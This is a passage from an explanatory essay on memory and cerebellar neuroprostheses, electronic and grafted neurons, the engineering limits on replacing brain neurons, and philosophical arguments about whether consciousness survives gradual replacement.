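Here w stands for the CA1 neuron's voltage, and the neuron fires (y = 1) when w reaches the threshold θ. The term ε is random noise, since real neurons do not respond identically every time. The other two terms are:

u(t) = k₀ + Σ kₙ(τ) xₙ(t − τ) + Σ qₙ(τ, τ′) xₙ(t − τ) xₙ(t − τ′)

a(t) = Σ h(τ) y(t − τ)

The sums cover delays of up to two seconds, and u also sums over all the recorded CA3 neurons. kₙ(τ) gives the effect of a single spike from neuron n after a delay τ. qₙ adds a correction for pairs of spikes from the same neuron, because two spikes in quick succession may have more, or less, than twice the effect of one. The term a describes how the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes make it more or less likely to fire again. The researchers estimate all these functions from recordings, using a statistical penalty that sets most of them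 to zero and keeps only those the data clearly require.

The equations describe what CA1 does without explaining why, and they contain no rule for learning. Once the researchers have fitted the functions, a given history of spikes always produces the same output probabilities in the model, whereas a living synapse may change with use.

#### Tests in rats

Song and colleagues checked the model on recordings from two rats. Each rat pressed a left or right lever, waited, and then had to press the opposite one to earn a reward. A separate program decoded from the spikes which lever the rat had pressed first. It was right 100% of the time for one rat and 91.3% for the other when it used the real CA1 spikes, and 91% and 87.5% of the time when it used the CA1 spikes that the model had predicted from CA3. The predictions therefore preserved most of the information about left and right, although the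 recordings covered only 26 CA3 and 19 CA1 neurons in the first rat and 43 and 17 in the second.

In an earlier experiment, the team had come closer to real replacement. They used a drug to disrupt the link between CA3 and CA1, then stimulated CA1 based on the model's predictions. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, rats succeeded on more than 90% of trials with the device and fewer than 50% without it, which is no better than guessing between two levers. But the experiment involved only one link and a task with two possible memories, and the cells on both sides of the link were still alive.

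#### Tests in people

The human volunteers were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The experiments generally ran as follows:

1. The patient sees a picture on a touchscreen and touches it. After a short delay, the patient picks it out from several others. The researchers record CA3 and CA1 over 100 or more such trials.
2. They fit the model to that patient's spikes.
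3. Some days later the patient repeats the task with new pictures. On some trials, the electrodes stimulate CA1 for four seconds as the picture appears. The pattern comes from the model or, as a control, is random. On other trials there is no stimulation.
4. At least 15 minutes later, the patient sees sets of three pictures and rates how familiar each one is. Nobody receives stimulation during this test.

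Hampson, Song and colleagues reported the first results in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). In a study of eight patients, stimulation with the model's pattern improved performance by 37% in the immediate task and by 35% in the delayed one, which tested memory after up to 75 minutes. These are relative gains, so a patient who normally remembered half the pictures would remember about two-thirds with a 35% improvement.

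A larger analysis, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), gives the actual scores for 24 stimulated patients from the same pool as the 2018 study. Some received patterns from the MIMO model. Others received a fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. The fixed patterns came from a second model, which the team had trained to recognise the category from a patient's spikes. The control for the fixed patterns was the pattern for a different category. The table gives the share of pictures that patients recognised in the delayed test.

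| Model and patients | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO, impaired memory (5) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| MIMO, normal memory (6) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Fixed, impaired memory (9) | 65.2% | 77.8% | 63.7% |
| Fixed, normal memory (10) | 71.4% | 80.9% | 73.9% |

Random pulses, used as a control, made performance considerably worse in patients with impaired memory, so not just any current in the hippocampus improves memory. The MIMO model must therefore capture something real about how CA1 behaves when a memory forms. However, the groups are tiny, and the researchers sorted patients into them after the experiment. For the fixed patterns, they also left out pictures of buildings, a category in which stimulation always lowered scores.

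That omission makes the result look better than it is. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reports on the fixed patterns in 14 patients, 12 of whom also appear in the 2022 paper, and includes buildings. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, the right pattern significantly improved memory in nine and worsened it in five. With all categories combined, three patients did better and four did worse. With only six or seven stimulated trials per combination, the study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a real effect, and a few of the 67 comparisons would look significant by luck.

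The wrong category's pattern helped in seven combinations and harmed in nine, so the patterns were not very specific to their categories. The best results came from the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category. These results are a reasonable lead for a treatment, but the patterns are far from a code for writing chosen memories into a brain.

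#### Why this is assistance

In Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), Hampson accurately described the device as intended "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it". The patients in the table recognised between 55% and 77% of the pictures without stimulation. Their hippocampus was already working, though poorly in some cases, and the device made it work somewhat better for a few seconds at a time.

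The device needs that working hippocampus at every stage. The researchers fit the MIMO model to spikes from the patient's successful trials, so a person who could no longer form memories would provide nothing to copy. During use, the model takes input from living CA3 cells, and the pulses act on living CA1 cells, which pass the signal on to the rest of the brain. Any lasting trace is stored in the patient's synapses, and the patient later recalls it without help. Roeder and colleagues accept in the 2022 paper that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory".

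### A chip that learned for the cerebellum

The clearest case of electronics taking over a brain circuit's function, including its ability to learn, comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that fine-tunes movement. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink at the tone. Neuroscientists understand the circuit behind this learning unusually well. One cluster of brainstem cells sends the cerebellum signals about the tone, and another sends signals about the puff. When the two signals coincide, synapses in the cerebellum change until the tone alone triggers a blink.

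An anaesthetised rat still blinks when a puff of air hits its eye, but it cannot learn to blink at a tone that comes before the puff. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A cerebellar neuroprosthetic system*, tested whether a computer model of the cerebellar circuit could restore this learning. They recorded the tone and puff signals on their way to the cerebellum, fed them into the model, and used its output to stimulate the brainstem cells that close the eyelid. After repeated pairings of tone and puff, the rat blinked at the tone. When the puffs stopped, the response faded, as it does in a normal animal. Hogri, Bamford and colleagues did the same with a purpose-built chip in 2015.

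Unlike the hippocampal model, this system learned the association from the rat's experience, using a learning rule that the engineers had taken from biology. It therefore needed no recordings of a healthy cerebellum performing the task, so in principle it could help an animal that had already lost the function.

However, the chip learned only one association and produced one movement, while a real cerebellum coordinates the whole body. The anaesthetic had silenced the biological circuit, not removed it, and the researchers did not show that an awake animal could use the device in daily life. Even in this simple task, drift in the recorded signals limited the 2014 model's performance, and Herreros and colleagues had to design a more stable version.

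### Electronic neurons in a lobster's circuit

Other researchers have connected living neurons to electronic ones, cell by cell. They most often use the pyloric network of lobsters and crabs, a group of about 14 neurons that makes muscles in part of the stomach contract in a steady rhythm. The network keeps producing this rhythm in a dish, and researchers can identify each type of cell.

Szücs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, built an analogue circuit that fires in bursts like a lobster neuron. They joined it to living cells with an artificial synapse. In its simplest form, such a connection measures the voltage on both sides and injects a current into the living cell:

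I = g (V_electronic − V_living)

The electronic neuron receives the opposite current, so the two neurons influence each other continuously. The constant g sets the strength of the connection. A positive g synchronises the cells, and a negative g drives them out of sync.

The researchers isolated some of the living neurons from the rest of their network, which disrupted the normal rhythm. When they connected the electronic neuron, the rhythm returned, even if that neuron had been firing irregularly on its own. The living and electronic neurons were therefore producing the rhythm together, rather than the electronic one simply imposing it.

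This is the closest result so far to the first step of gradual replacement, because an electronic neuron worked as part of a living circuit. But the conditions were highly favourable. The neurons lay exposed in a dish, the researchers could put an electrode into each one, and the artificial cell had to maintain a rhythm but did not have to store anything a lobster had learned.

The designers of the cochlear implant, the cerebellar chip and the electronic lobster neuron knew what the missing part was supposed to do. A hair cell signals vibration at one pitch, and the eyeblink circuit links a warning to a blink. Berger's team did not know what the spikes in CA3 and CA1 meant, so they had to copy a working hippocampus. Electronics has so far replaced sensory input and small circuits that scientists already understood well.

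## Could electronics replace every neuron?

Replacing every neuron in a brain with an electronic device would break no known law of physics. But engineers cannot reach most of the neurons in a living brain, and silicon circuits that closely imitate real neurons use hundreds of times too much power. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour a substitute would have to copy. Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by using living cells instead.

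### Reaching 86 billion neurons

To replace a neuron, engineers would first have to record its activity to find out what it does. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed 56 studies from five decades and found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected it to reach 1,000 within about 15 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, judges that this forecast has largely held. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best electrode probes now record several thousand neurons, though mostly in laboratory animals.

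The number of doublings between 1,000 neurons and a whole human brain is:

log₂ (86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 26.4

At 7.4 years each, the required doublings would take 195 years. Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s leaves 13 years until the end of 2039, so the number would have to double every six months.

The pace has picked up since 2011. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) found that electrode recordings had grown faster than the original trend. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a blog post that refits their data, puts the current doubling time at 3.6 years. Stevenson then repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, although the Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven.

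| Doubling time | Basis | Years from 1,000 to 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 195 |
| 5.6 years | Stevenson's slower estimate, 2021 | 148 |
| 4.5 years | Stevenson's faster estimate, 2021 | 119 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, 2021 | 95 |
| 0.5 years | Rate required to finish by the end of 2039 | 13 |

The table uses a constant rate. In the xcorr model the doubling time keeps shrinking, but even that model predicts only a million neurons by 2045.

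Microscopes can follow more neurons than electrodes can. If neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active, a camera can record about a million of them at once in a mouse's cortex, and xcorr estimates that this number doubles in a little under two years. Reaching the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 16.4 doublings, or about 33 years at two years each. However, the glow changes too slowly to show more than roughly when each spike occurred. Visible light also scatters within a fraction of a millimetre of brain tissue, so most of a human brain would be out of sight. Even for a mouse, Urai and colleagues guess that recording every neuron is somewhere between two decades and more than a century away.

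Gradual replacement might not require recording the whole brain at once. Surgeons could replace neurons one patch at a time, and each electronic neuron would have to exchange signals only with its own partners. But a cortical neuron has many partners. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) gives the density of mouse cortex as about 92,000 neurons and nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, or roughly 11,000 synapses per neuron. The electrodes in today's implants do not connect to any synapses. A full substitute for one neuron would have to take over thousands of synapses without disturbing others about a micrometre away.

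Hardware also takes up room. Marblestone and colleagues assume, as a first guess, that instruments can displace at most 1% of a brain's volume without damaging it. They estimate that software can tell apart at best about ten neurons per electrode, so a mouse brain would need 7.5 million electrodes. At the same ratio, a human brain would need 8.6 billion. If each electrode had a three-centimetre wire, the wires could be no more than about 0.24 micrometres thick to stay within the 1% limit. By comparison, the 704 electrodes implanted in one macaque's cortex were each 50 micrometres thick.

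The limit is less strict for replacement than for recording, because every neuron that surgeons remove makes room for its substitute. But their tools still have to reach each neuron. Dense implants could damage blood vessels and cause a stroke, or cut the long fibres that connect distant regions. Glia, the brain's supporting cells, also form scars around foreign objects, and these scars can insulate an electrode from nearby neurons. T15's electrodes have lasted well, but they occupy only a small part of his cortex.

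Sending precise signals into the brain is harder than recording them. Current from an electrode spreads through the tissue and easily excites axons passing nearby. In 2009 Mark Histed and colleagues used a microscope to watch the cortex of animals during weak stimulation, and found that it activated a sparse set of neurons, some of them far from the electrode's tip. An electrode therefore cannot reliably make one chosen neuron fire without activating its neighbours. Light offers finer control if researchers first add a gene that makes the neurons respond to it (optogenetics), but tissue scatters the light and limits how deep it can reach.

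### Power and heat

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Shared equally among its neurons, that is:

20 watts ÷ 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.23 nanowatts per neuron

This average covers the upkeep of synapses and supporting cells as well as the spikes themselves.

*Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), by Kamal Abu-Hassan, Alain Nogaret and colleagues, described silicon circuits that closely reproduced the electrical responses of two types of rat neuron, one from the hippocampus and one that helps to control breathing. Each circuit used 140 nanowatts, about 600 times the brain's average per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion circuits, one for each neuron in the human brain, would use 12 kilowatts.

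Two devices from 2025 suggest that electronic neurons can use much less energy. Jun Yao and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built one around protein filaments that bacteria produce. Its pulses are about a tenth of a volt, similar to a living neuron's, whereas earlier artificial neurons typically needed about ten times that voltage. Joshua Yang and colleagues at the University of Southern California made a neuron in which silver ions move through a thin layer of material, much as charged atoms move through a living cell's membrane. Each spike uses on the order of a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule).

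Low-voltage neurons solve only part of the power problem, because synapses also use energy. A device that uses one picojoule per spike and fires once per second needs only about 1/230 of the brain's power budget per neuron. But if a neuron has 11,000 synapses and each receives one signal per second, that budget allows only about 0.02 picojoules per signal. A device that used one picojoule per signal would need almost 50 times the budget, not counting the energy needed to store or change the strength of synapses.

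Brain tissue can warm by about 2 °C for some hours without severe damage, and Marblestone and colleagues calculate that a half-gram mouse brain could absorb about 40 milliwatts before reaching that point. At the same rate per gram, a human brain could get rid of roughly 100 watts, mainly through the blood. This is a crude extrapolation, and hot spots could do damage well below that total. Still, an electronic brain could use several times the 20 watts of a biological one without overheating, provided that it kept the blood supply or had an equally good cooling system. At 12 kilowatts it would overheat. It would also need a power source, which at 100 watts would have to supply 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 40 laptop batteries' worth.

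Electronics could become far more efficient before reaching the limits of physics. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that merely recording the whole brain with implanted electronics would require devices 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as those of 2013. But digital circuits of that time used over 10,000 times as much energy per bit as the practical minimum the paper assumes, so better electronics could in principle close the gap.

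The philosopher Paul Thagard draws a stronger conclusion from the brain's energy efficiency. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he argues against the view that thinking does not depend on any particular material. All real information processing uses energy, and the amount depends on the material. The claim that a mind could run on anything therefore ignores the energy requirements that every real mind has to meet.

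Thagard is right that energy use can rule out a design that seems workable in theory. But his argument cannot show that electronic minds are impossible, because a machine that needs a thousand times as much energy can still do the same work if it gets that energy. The argument is strongest against replacing neurons inside the skull, where an extra kilowatt would be fatal. A program in a data centre can draw megawatts, so the objection there is about cost.

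### How complicated is one neuron?

Point neurons leave out the long branches, called dendrites, on which real neurons receive most of their inputs. These branches do some processing of their own. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, a doctoral thesis, includes a well-known attempt to measure how much difference this makes, first published in 2021 with Idan Segev and Michael London. The method was as follows:

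1. The researchers took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, including its branches and ion channels.
2. They bombarded the model's synapses with varied patterns of spikes and recorded when it fired.
3. They trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond.
4. They varied the size of the networks to find the smallest one that predicted well.

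A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a simple threshold neuron, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detailed pyramidal cell required a network of five to eight layers. *Functional Connectome* (2022) reports that the best one had seven hidden layers of 128 units each, or 896 units in total.

Most of the extra complexity came from NMDA receptors, which pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited. Inputs that arrive close together on the same branch therefore reinforce one another, so a branch can respond to a particular pattern of inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

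Running such a network for every neuron would take far too much power. Six sets of 128 × 128 connections link its seven hidden layers, so each prediction takes at least 98,000 multiplications. At 1,000 predictions per second, and assuming an optimistic 0.1 picojoules per multiplication, the network would use about 10 microwatts, roughly 40,000 times the brain's average per neuron. Not every neuron would need this much computation, though. Granule cells in the cerebellum, which make up at least half of the brain's neurons, have only a few inputs each.

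The size of the network also exaggerates the neuron's complexity, because it partly reflects how poorly a standard network suits the task. *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* (2023) describes a network designed around how dendrites work. It has separate time constants for the rise and fall of each input, and extra terms for interactions between pairs of inputs. With only two layers, it predicted the voltage and spikes of three detailed neuron models, including a layer 5 pyramidal cell with 1,278 synapses. An electronic neuron built on similar principles might need far less computation than 896 general-purpose units.

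The networks in both studies imitated computer models rather than living cells, so they lack any process that those models leave out. In particular, their synapses did not learn, but the synapses of an electronic substitute would have to, over periods from seconds to years. The cerebellar chip learned one reflex, but nobody has a complete set of learning rules for the cortex.

A neuron also sends and receives signals outside its synapses. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin diffuse through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons respond. Some neurons exchange current directly through pores called gap junctions. Glia clear away used neurotransmitter and affect the strength of synapses. A substitute that handled only spikes would miss much of this activity, and its neighbours would no longer receive the chemicals that the original cell released. According to Zanichelli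 and colleagues, it is still unknown which of these processes a faithful copy needs, and only experiments can settle the question.

### Would a perfect substitute have to be alive?

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a substitute able to do everything a neuron does would have to be very much like a neuron. Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Cao disputes what many of them infer from this, that silicon neurons could replace biological ones without changing the mind as long as each produced the right spikes in response to the spikes it received.

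Cao objects that this description leaves out most of a neuron's function. Nitric oxide, for example, is a gas that passes through cell membranes and can affect neighbouring cells without a synapse. An electronic neuron would have to detect it, release it at the right times and change its own behaviour in response. It would have to do the same for many other chemicals, and also grow and withdraw connections. Each requirement narrows the choice of materials, so on Cao's view a neuron's function largely determines what it can be made of. A device that met all the requirements would need something like a membrane, receptors and an internal chemistry, and would hardly count as electronics.

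Functionalists usually reply that a substitute need not copy every effect a neuron has. A neuron warms its surroundings and takes up space, but few people would count either as part of thinking. Designers could ignore any process that makes no lasting difference to the brain's behaviour and reproduce the effects of the others by different means. For instance, a sensor could detect dopamine and adjust a circuit's threshold without containing a dopamine receptor. Yao's artificial neuron already does something similar, since chemicals in the fluid around it change how it fires.

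Some evidence supports the reply. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of which had detailed branches and ion channels. A second version used only point neurons and gave results consistent with the first. The detail of individual cells may therefore matter less in a large network than Beniaguev's result suggests. Brains also tolerate a lot of randomness. Synapses often fail to release their neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, and ion channels open and close at random, so a substitute with small errors might be at least as reliable as the cell it replaced.

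However, the agreement between two models of the visual cortex does not show that either matches a living mouse, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* calls the level of detail that a model needs "the great computational unknown". Slow processes, such as the growth of new synapses or changes in which genes are active, are the most likely to be missing. A patient with a few thousand electronic neurons might seem fine for weeks and then gradually lose the ability to learn, a problem that short experiments would not reveal.

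The reply is more convincing for some parts of the brain than for others. A cochlear implant works although it reproduces almost none of a hair cell's chemistry, because the hearing nerve needs little more than pulses in the right places. A substitute in the cortex would need to learn for decades among living cells that communicate chemically, so Cao's objection is much stronger there. The objection would weaken if surgeons replaced a whole region at once, because the devices inside it could communicate electrically and only those at its edge would have to interact with living tissue. But that would give up the main attraction of gradual replacement, which is that each step is tiny.

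Even if Cao's argument is entirely correct, replacement therefore remains possible in principle, but with artificial cells instead of chips. Better engineering could overcome the limits on wires, heat and power, by contrast, without changing what the parts are made of. As of 2026, nobody is close to overcoming either kind of obstacle, and trends in chip design are of little use in predicting when the one Cao describes will be overcome.

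### Using living cells instead

If a good substitute for a neuron has to resemble a cell, engineers could start with living cells. A patent granted to Neuralink on 17 November 2026 covers a brain-computer interface made partly of living neurons. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), technicians would prepare cortical neurons outside the body and lay them on the brain's surface. Over several weeks, the neurons would grow fibres down into the cortex and form synapses there. A camera would record the grafted cells, which glow when active, and a light would make them fire.

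In the patent's experiments, eleven mice learned to change the pitch of a tone by altering the activity of their grafted neurons, and as a group they did better than chance by the third day of training. Sending information in was less successful, as only three of seven mice learned to respond when light activated the graft. According to the patent, the others failed because too few of the grafted cells had taken up the gene for light sensitivity. Neuralink has not disclosed whether it is still developing the idea.

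Science Corporation, which makes the PRIMA retinal chip, is working on a similar device. Two of its founders are among the inventors on Neuralink's patent. In a 2024 experiment, its researchers put about 90,000 mouse neurons into tiny wells on a piece of glass and placed the glass on a mouse's brain, cells facing down. Three weeks later, about half the wells still held labelled neurons, and five of nine mice learned to report when a light switched the cells on. In November 2026, the company's chief executive, Max Hodak, said it hoped to test such a device in a person within 16 months.

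Grafted neurons form their own synapses and need no wires in the brain, so they avoid two of the worst problems with electrodes. But nobody controls which of the brain's neurons they connect to. They also add to the brain's original neurons rather than replacing them. The technique could greatly improve brain-computer interfaces without bringing anyone closer to an electronic brain.

Jean Hébert, a biologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, wants to replace brain tissue with young tissue instead of electronics. Hébert aims to reverse ageing in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that supports reasoning, language and long-term memory. Surgeons would replace it a little at a time, with enough time between operations for the new tissue to connect and take over the old tissue's functions. *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* (Regalado,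 2024) reported that ARPA-H, an American government agency for ambitious medical research, had hired Hébert to lead work on "functional brain tissue replacement". Fight Aging!'s *Towards Progressive Replacement of the Aging Neocortex* adds that Hébert had proposed a $110 million project to test the idea in monkeys and other animals.

Hébert bases his case on two observations. First, functions can move around the neocortex. One man's tumour grew so slowly that his brain apparently shifted memories and abilities elsewhere, and neither his speech nor his behaviour seemed to change, even after surgeons removed the tumour. Second, immature neurons transplanted into an adult brain can survive and work. Chace reports in *Preventing the brain from aging* that Hébert's laboratory is testing two replacement methods in mice.

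An experiment published in Nature in September 2026 shows how well new tissue can integrate. Researchers engineered mice to lack nearly all of their cerebral cortex and, soon after the mice were born, transplanted human cortical organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells, into them (The Transmitter, *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex*, 2026). The human tissue filled the empty space and formed working connections to the mouse's brain and spinal cord, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026).

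These results support the claim that new tissue can connect to a brain, which is the easier half of Hébert's proposal. The mice were newborn and had no cortex to replace, so the experiment could not test whether new tissue takes over what old tissue has learned. A fresh graft contains none of the patient's memories, though Hébert hopes it would arrive "ready to absorb and learn your information". A memory that depends on particular synapses will survive only if the brain copies it elsewhere before surgeons remove them. The man with the tumour shows that this can happen to some extent over years, in one part of one brain. Replacing the whole neocortex would require the brain to do this repeatedly, including with memories it had already moved.

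MIT Technology Review's survey *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) groups attempts to augment living brains together with freezing brains and uploading memories to the cloud, since all aim to keep a mind going. The differences matter more for a singularity. The neocortex contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Hébert's patients would still think with living cells at the usual speed, and nobody could pause, duplicate or accelerate them.

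## Would the same conscious person survive the replacement?

Suppose engineers solved the problems of wiring, heat and chemistry, and replaced all of a person's neurons with electronic ones that behaved identically. The person would walk and talk as before, but it would be uncertain whether the electronic brain had any experiences, and whether it belonged to the original person or to a replica. These questions are separate because a copy could be conscious and still be somebody else, as an identical twin is. Philosophers disagree about both, and nobody has proposed an experiment that would settle either.

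### The thought experiment

An early version of the replacement thought experiment comes from a dispute about whether computers can understand. The philosopher John Searle held that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, which depends on the causal powers of the brain's material. The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1980) replied, in *The "causal power" of machines*, by imagining chips gradually replacing someone's brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. If Searle were right, the person would keep talking normally but "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn found this astonishing and took it as a reason to doubt Searle.

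In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists keep a man's brain alive in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by triggering the right patterns of spikes. When an accident splits the brain, they decide that only the pattern matters, so they put the halves in separate baths and play each half the signals it would have received from the other. A thousand years later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant, and the attendants replace neurons that wear out. One of them then realises that if position, timing and causal connection are all irrelevant, the neurons firing in any passer-by's head already supply every possible experience, and the project is pointless.

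Zuboff's replacements are ordinary neurons, but the story suggests that electronic replacements would also have to cause one another's activity, as the original parts did. Electronics that merely replayed a recording of someone's spikes would not meet this condition.

The roboticist Hans Moravec turned the idea into a surgical procedure. In Moravec's *After Life* (1989), a robot surgeon operates on a patient who stays awake:

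1. The surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and records its signals.
2. It writes a program that models this layer, and adjusts the program until its output almost perfectly matches the tissue's.
3. The patient presses a button that lets the program override the tissue, and compares the two.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

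At the end of Moravec's procedure, the patient's skull is empty and their mind runs on a computer beside the operating table. The patient has become software, which they can speed up or copy.

The button is less reassuring than it seems, because the patient's report depends on the rest of the brain, which receives the same signals whether or not the button is pressed. The patient would therefore report no difference even if some experience had vanished.

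### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to settle by argument what the button cannot. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, in enough detail to fix how it would behave. Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever their material. The fading qualia argument runs roughly as follows:

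1. Suppose that an electronic duplicate of a conscious person, with the same functional organisation, has no experiences.
2. A series of tiny replacements, none of which alters the functional organisation, leads from the person to the duplicate.
3. Along the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades by degrees.
4. It is very unlikely to stop suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then abolish a whole field of experience.
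5. It is very unlikely to fade, because someone halfway along would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.
6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore very unlikely to be true.

Chalmers imagines Joe, a person halfway through the replacement, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge.

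A critic can reject any step from 2 to 5. One reason to reject step 2 is Rosa Cao's view that only something very like a living cell could do a neuron's job. Chalmers replies that his principle concerns true duplicates, so it would hold even if nobody could build one from silicon. This is correct, but it doesn't settle what would happen to a patient whose electronic neurons only approximate the originals.

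Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, denies step 3. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and a brain has to consist of living tissue, then replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the thing producing it counts as a brain. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, not even a faint one. His experience therefore neither fades nor stops at a sharp boundary. The drawback is that there may be no fact about whether someone is conscious, which is hard to believe of one's own case.

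Step 4 assumes that small causes have small effects. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, warn philosophers to handle that assumption with care, because in a bifurcation a slight change in conditions tips a system into a quite different state. Chalmers answers that such changes in nature are steep rather than truly discontinuous, so some intermediate stages would remain. Surgeons could stop at one of them, leaving the patient in Joe's position.

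Most of the dispute is about step 5. Searle imagined a patient who is going blind as the silicon spreads and wants to say so, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. The patient has lost control of their behaviour but is not deceived about their experience. Chalmers objects that the patient's horror would have to occur somewhere in the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported the thought "nice basketball game", so there is no room in the system for a new thought.

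That reply defeats Searle's version but not a simpler one, in which Joe is mistaken about his own experience. Chalmers considers this implausible because Joe reasons perfectly well, unlike people who are blind and deny it. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe is not healthy, since his introspection is failing badly. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only if function alone counts, which is the point in dispute. Block's objection seems right, because all the evidence that people are usually correct about whether they are in pain comes from brains made of neurons.

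### Dancing qualia

A second argument is meant to rule out a duplicate that is conscious but has different experiences:

1. Suppose that the duplicate sees blue where the original person sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the experience noticeably.
3. Give the person the electronic circuit for that stage as a backup, with a switch between it and the living tissue.
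4. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the person's experience dance between the two colours.
5. The person's functional organisation never changes, so they notice nothing.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a large change, so the supposition is almost certainly false.

Chalmers concedes that step 2 leaves room for very mild differences, spread over stages too small to notice. The switch also cannot test a duplicate that runs much faster than the original, because the two circuits would fall out of sync. Chalmers would test a slowed-down version instead, and thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change experience. The exception still matters because the emulations that Moravec and others imagine would think a thousand times faster than people.

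Step 6 is again the weakest. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that it is not absurd for introspection to miss a real difference if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals. Chalmers's answer to anyone who accepts this is that the molecules in a living brain change all the time, so if experience depends on such details, everyone's colours may already be dancing. In 1995 he considered dancing qualia the more convincing argument, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers has since come to prefer fading qualia.

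Chalmers presents both arguments as plausibility arguments, not proofs. They show that denying consciousness to a perfect duplicate has awkward consequences, but anyone who already thinks experience depends on what a system is made of can accept those consequences.

### Does consciousness require life?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that probably only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A computer that models a rainstorm does not get wet, and Seth sees no reason to expect a computer that models a brain to have experiences unless consciousness is itself a kind of computation. Chalmers uses the same example to argue the opposite. He accepts that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks a simulated consciousness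 would likewise be real.

Seth argues that a brain's activity cannot be separated from its upkeep. Some spikes appear to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, which computers do not. Seth connects this to predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain also makes such guesses about the state of the body, to keep it alive, and Seth suspects that all experience grows out of this regulation. He does not claim to have disproved machine consciousness. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he leaves room for artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

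Even sympathetic commentators dispute the details. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but calls the reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems, in which case engineers might build them into a machine. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

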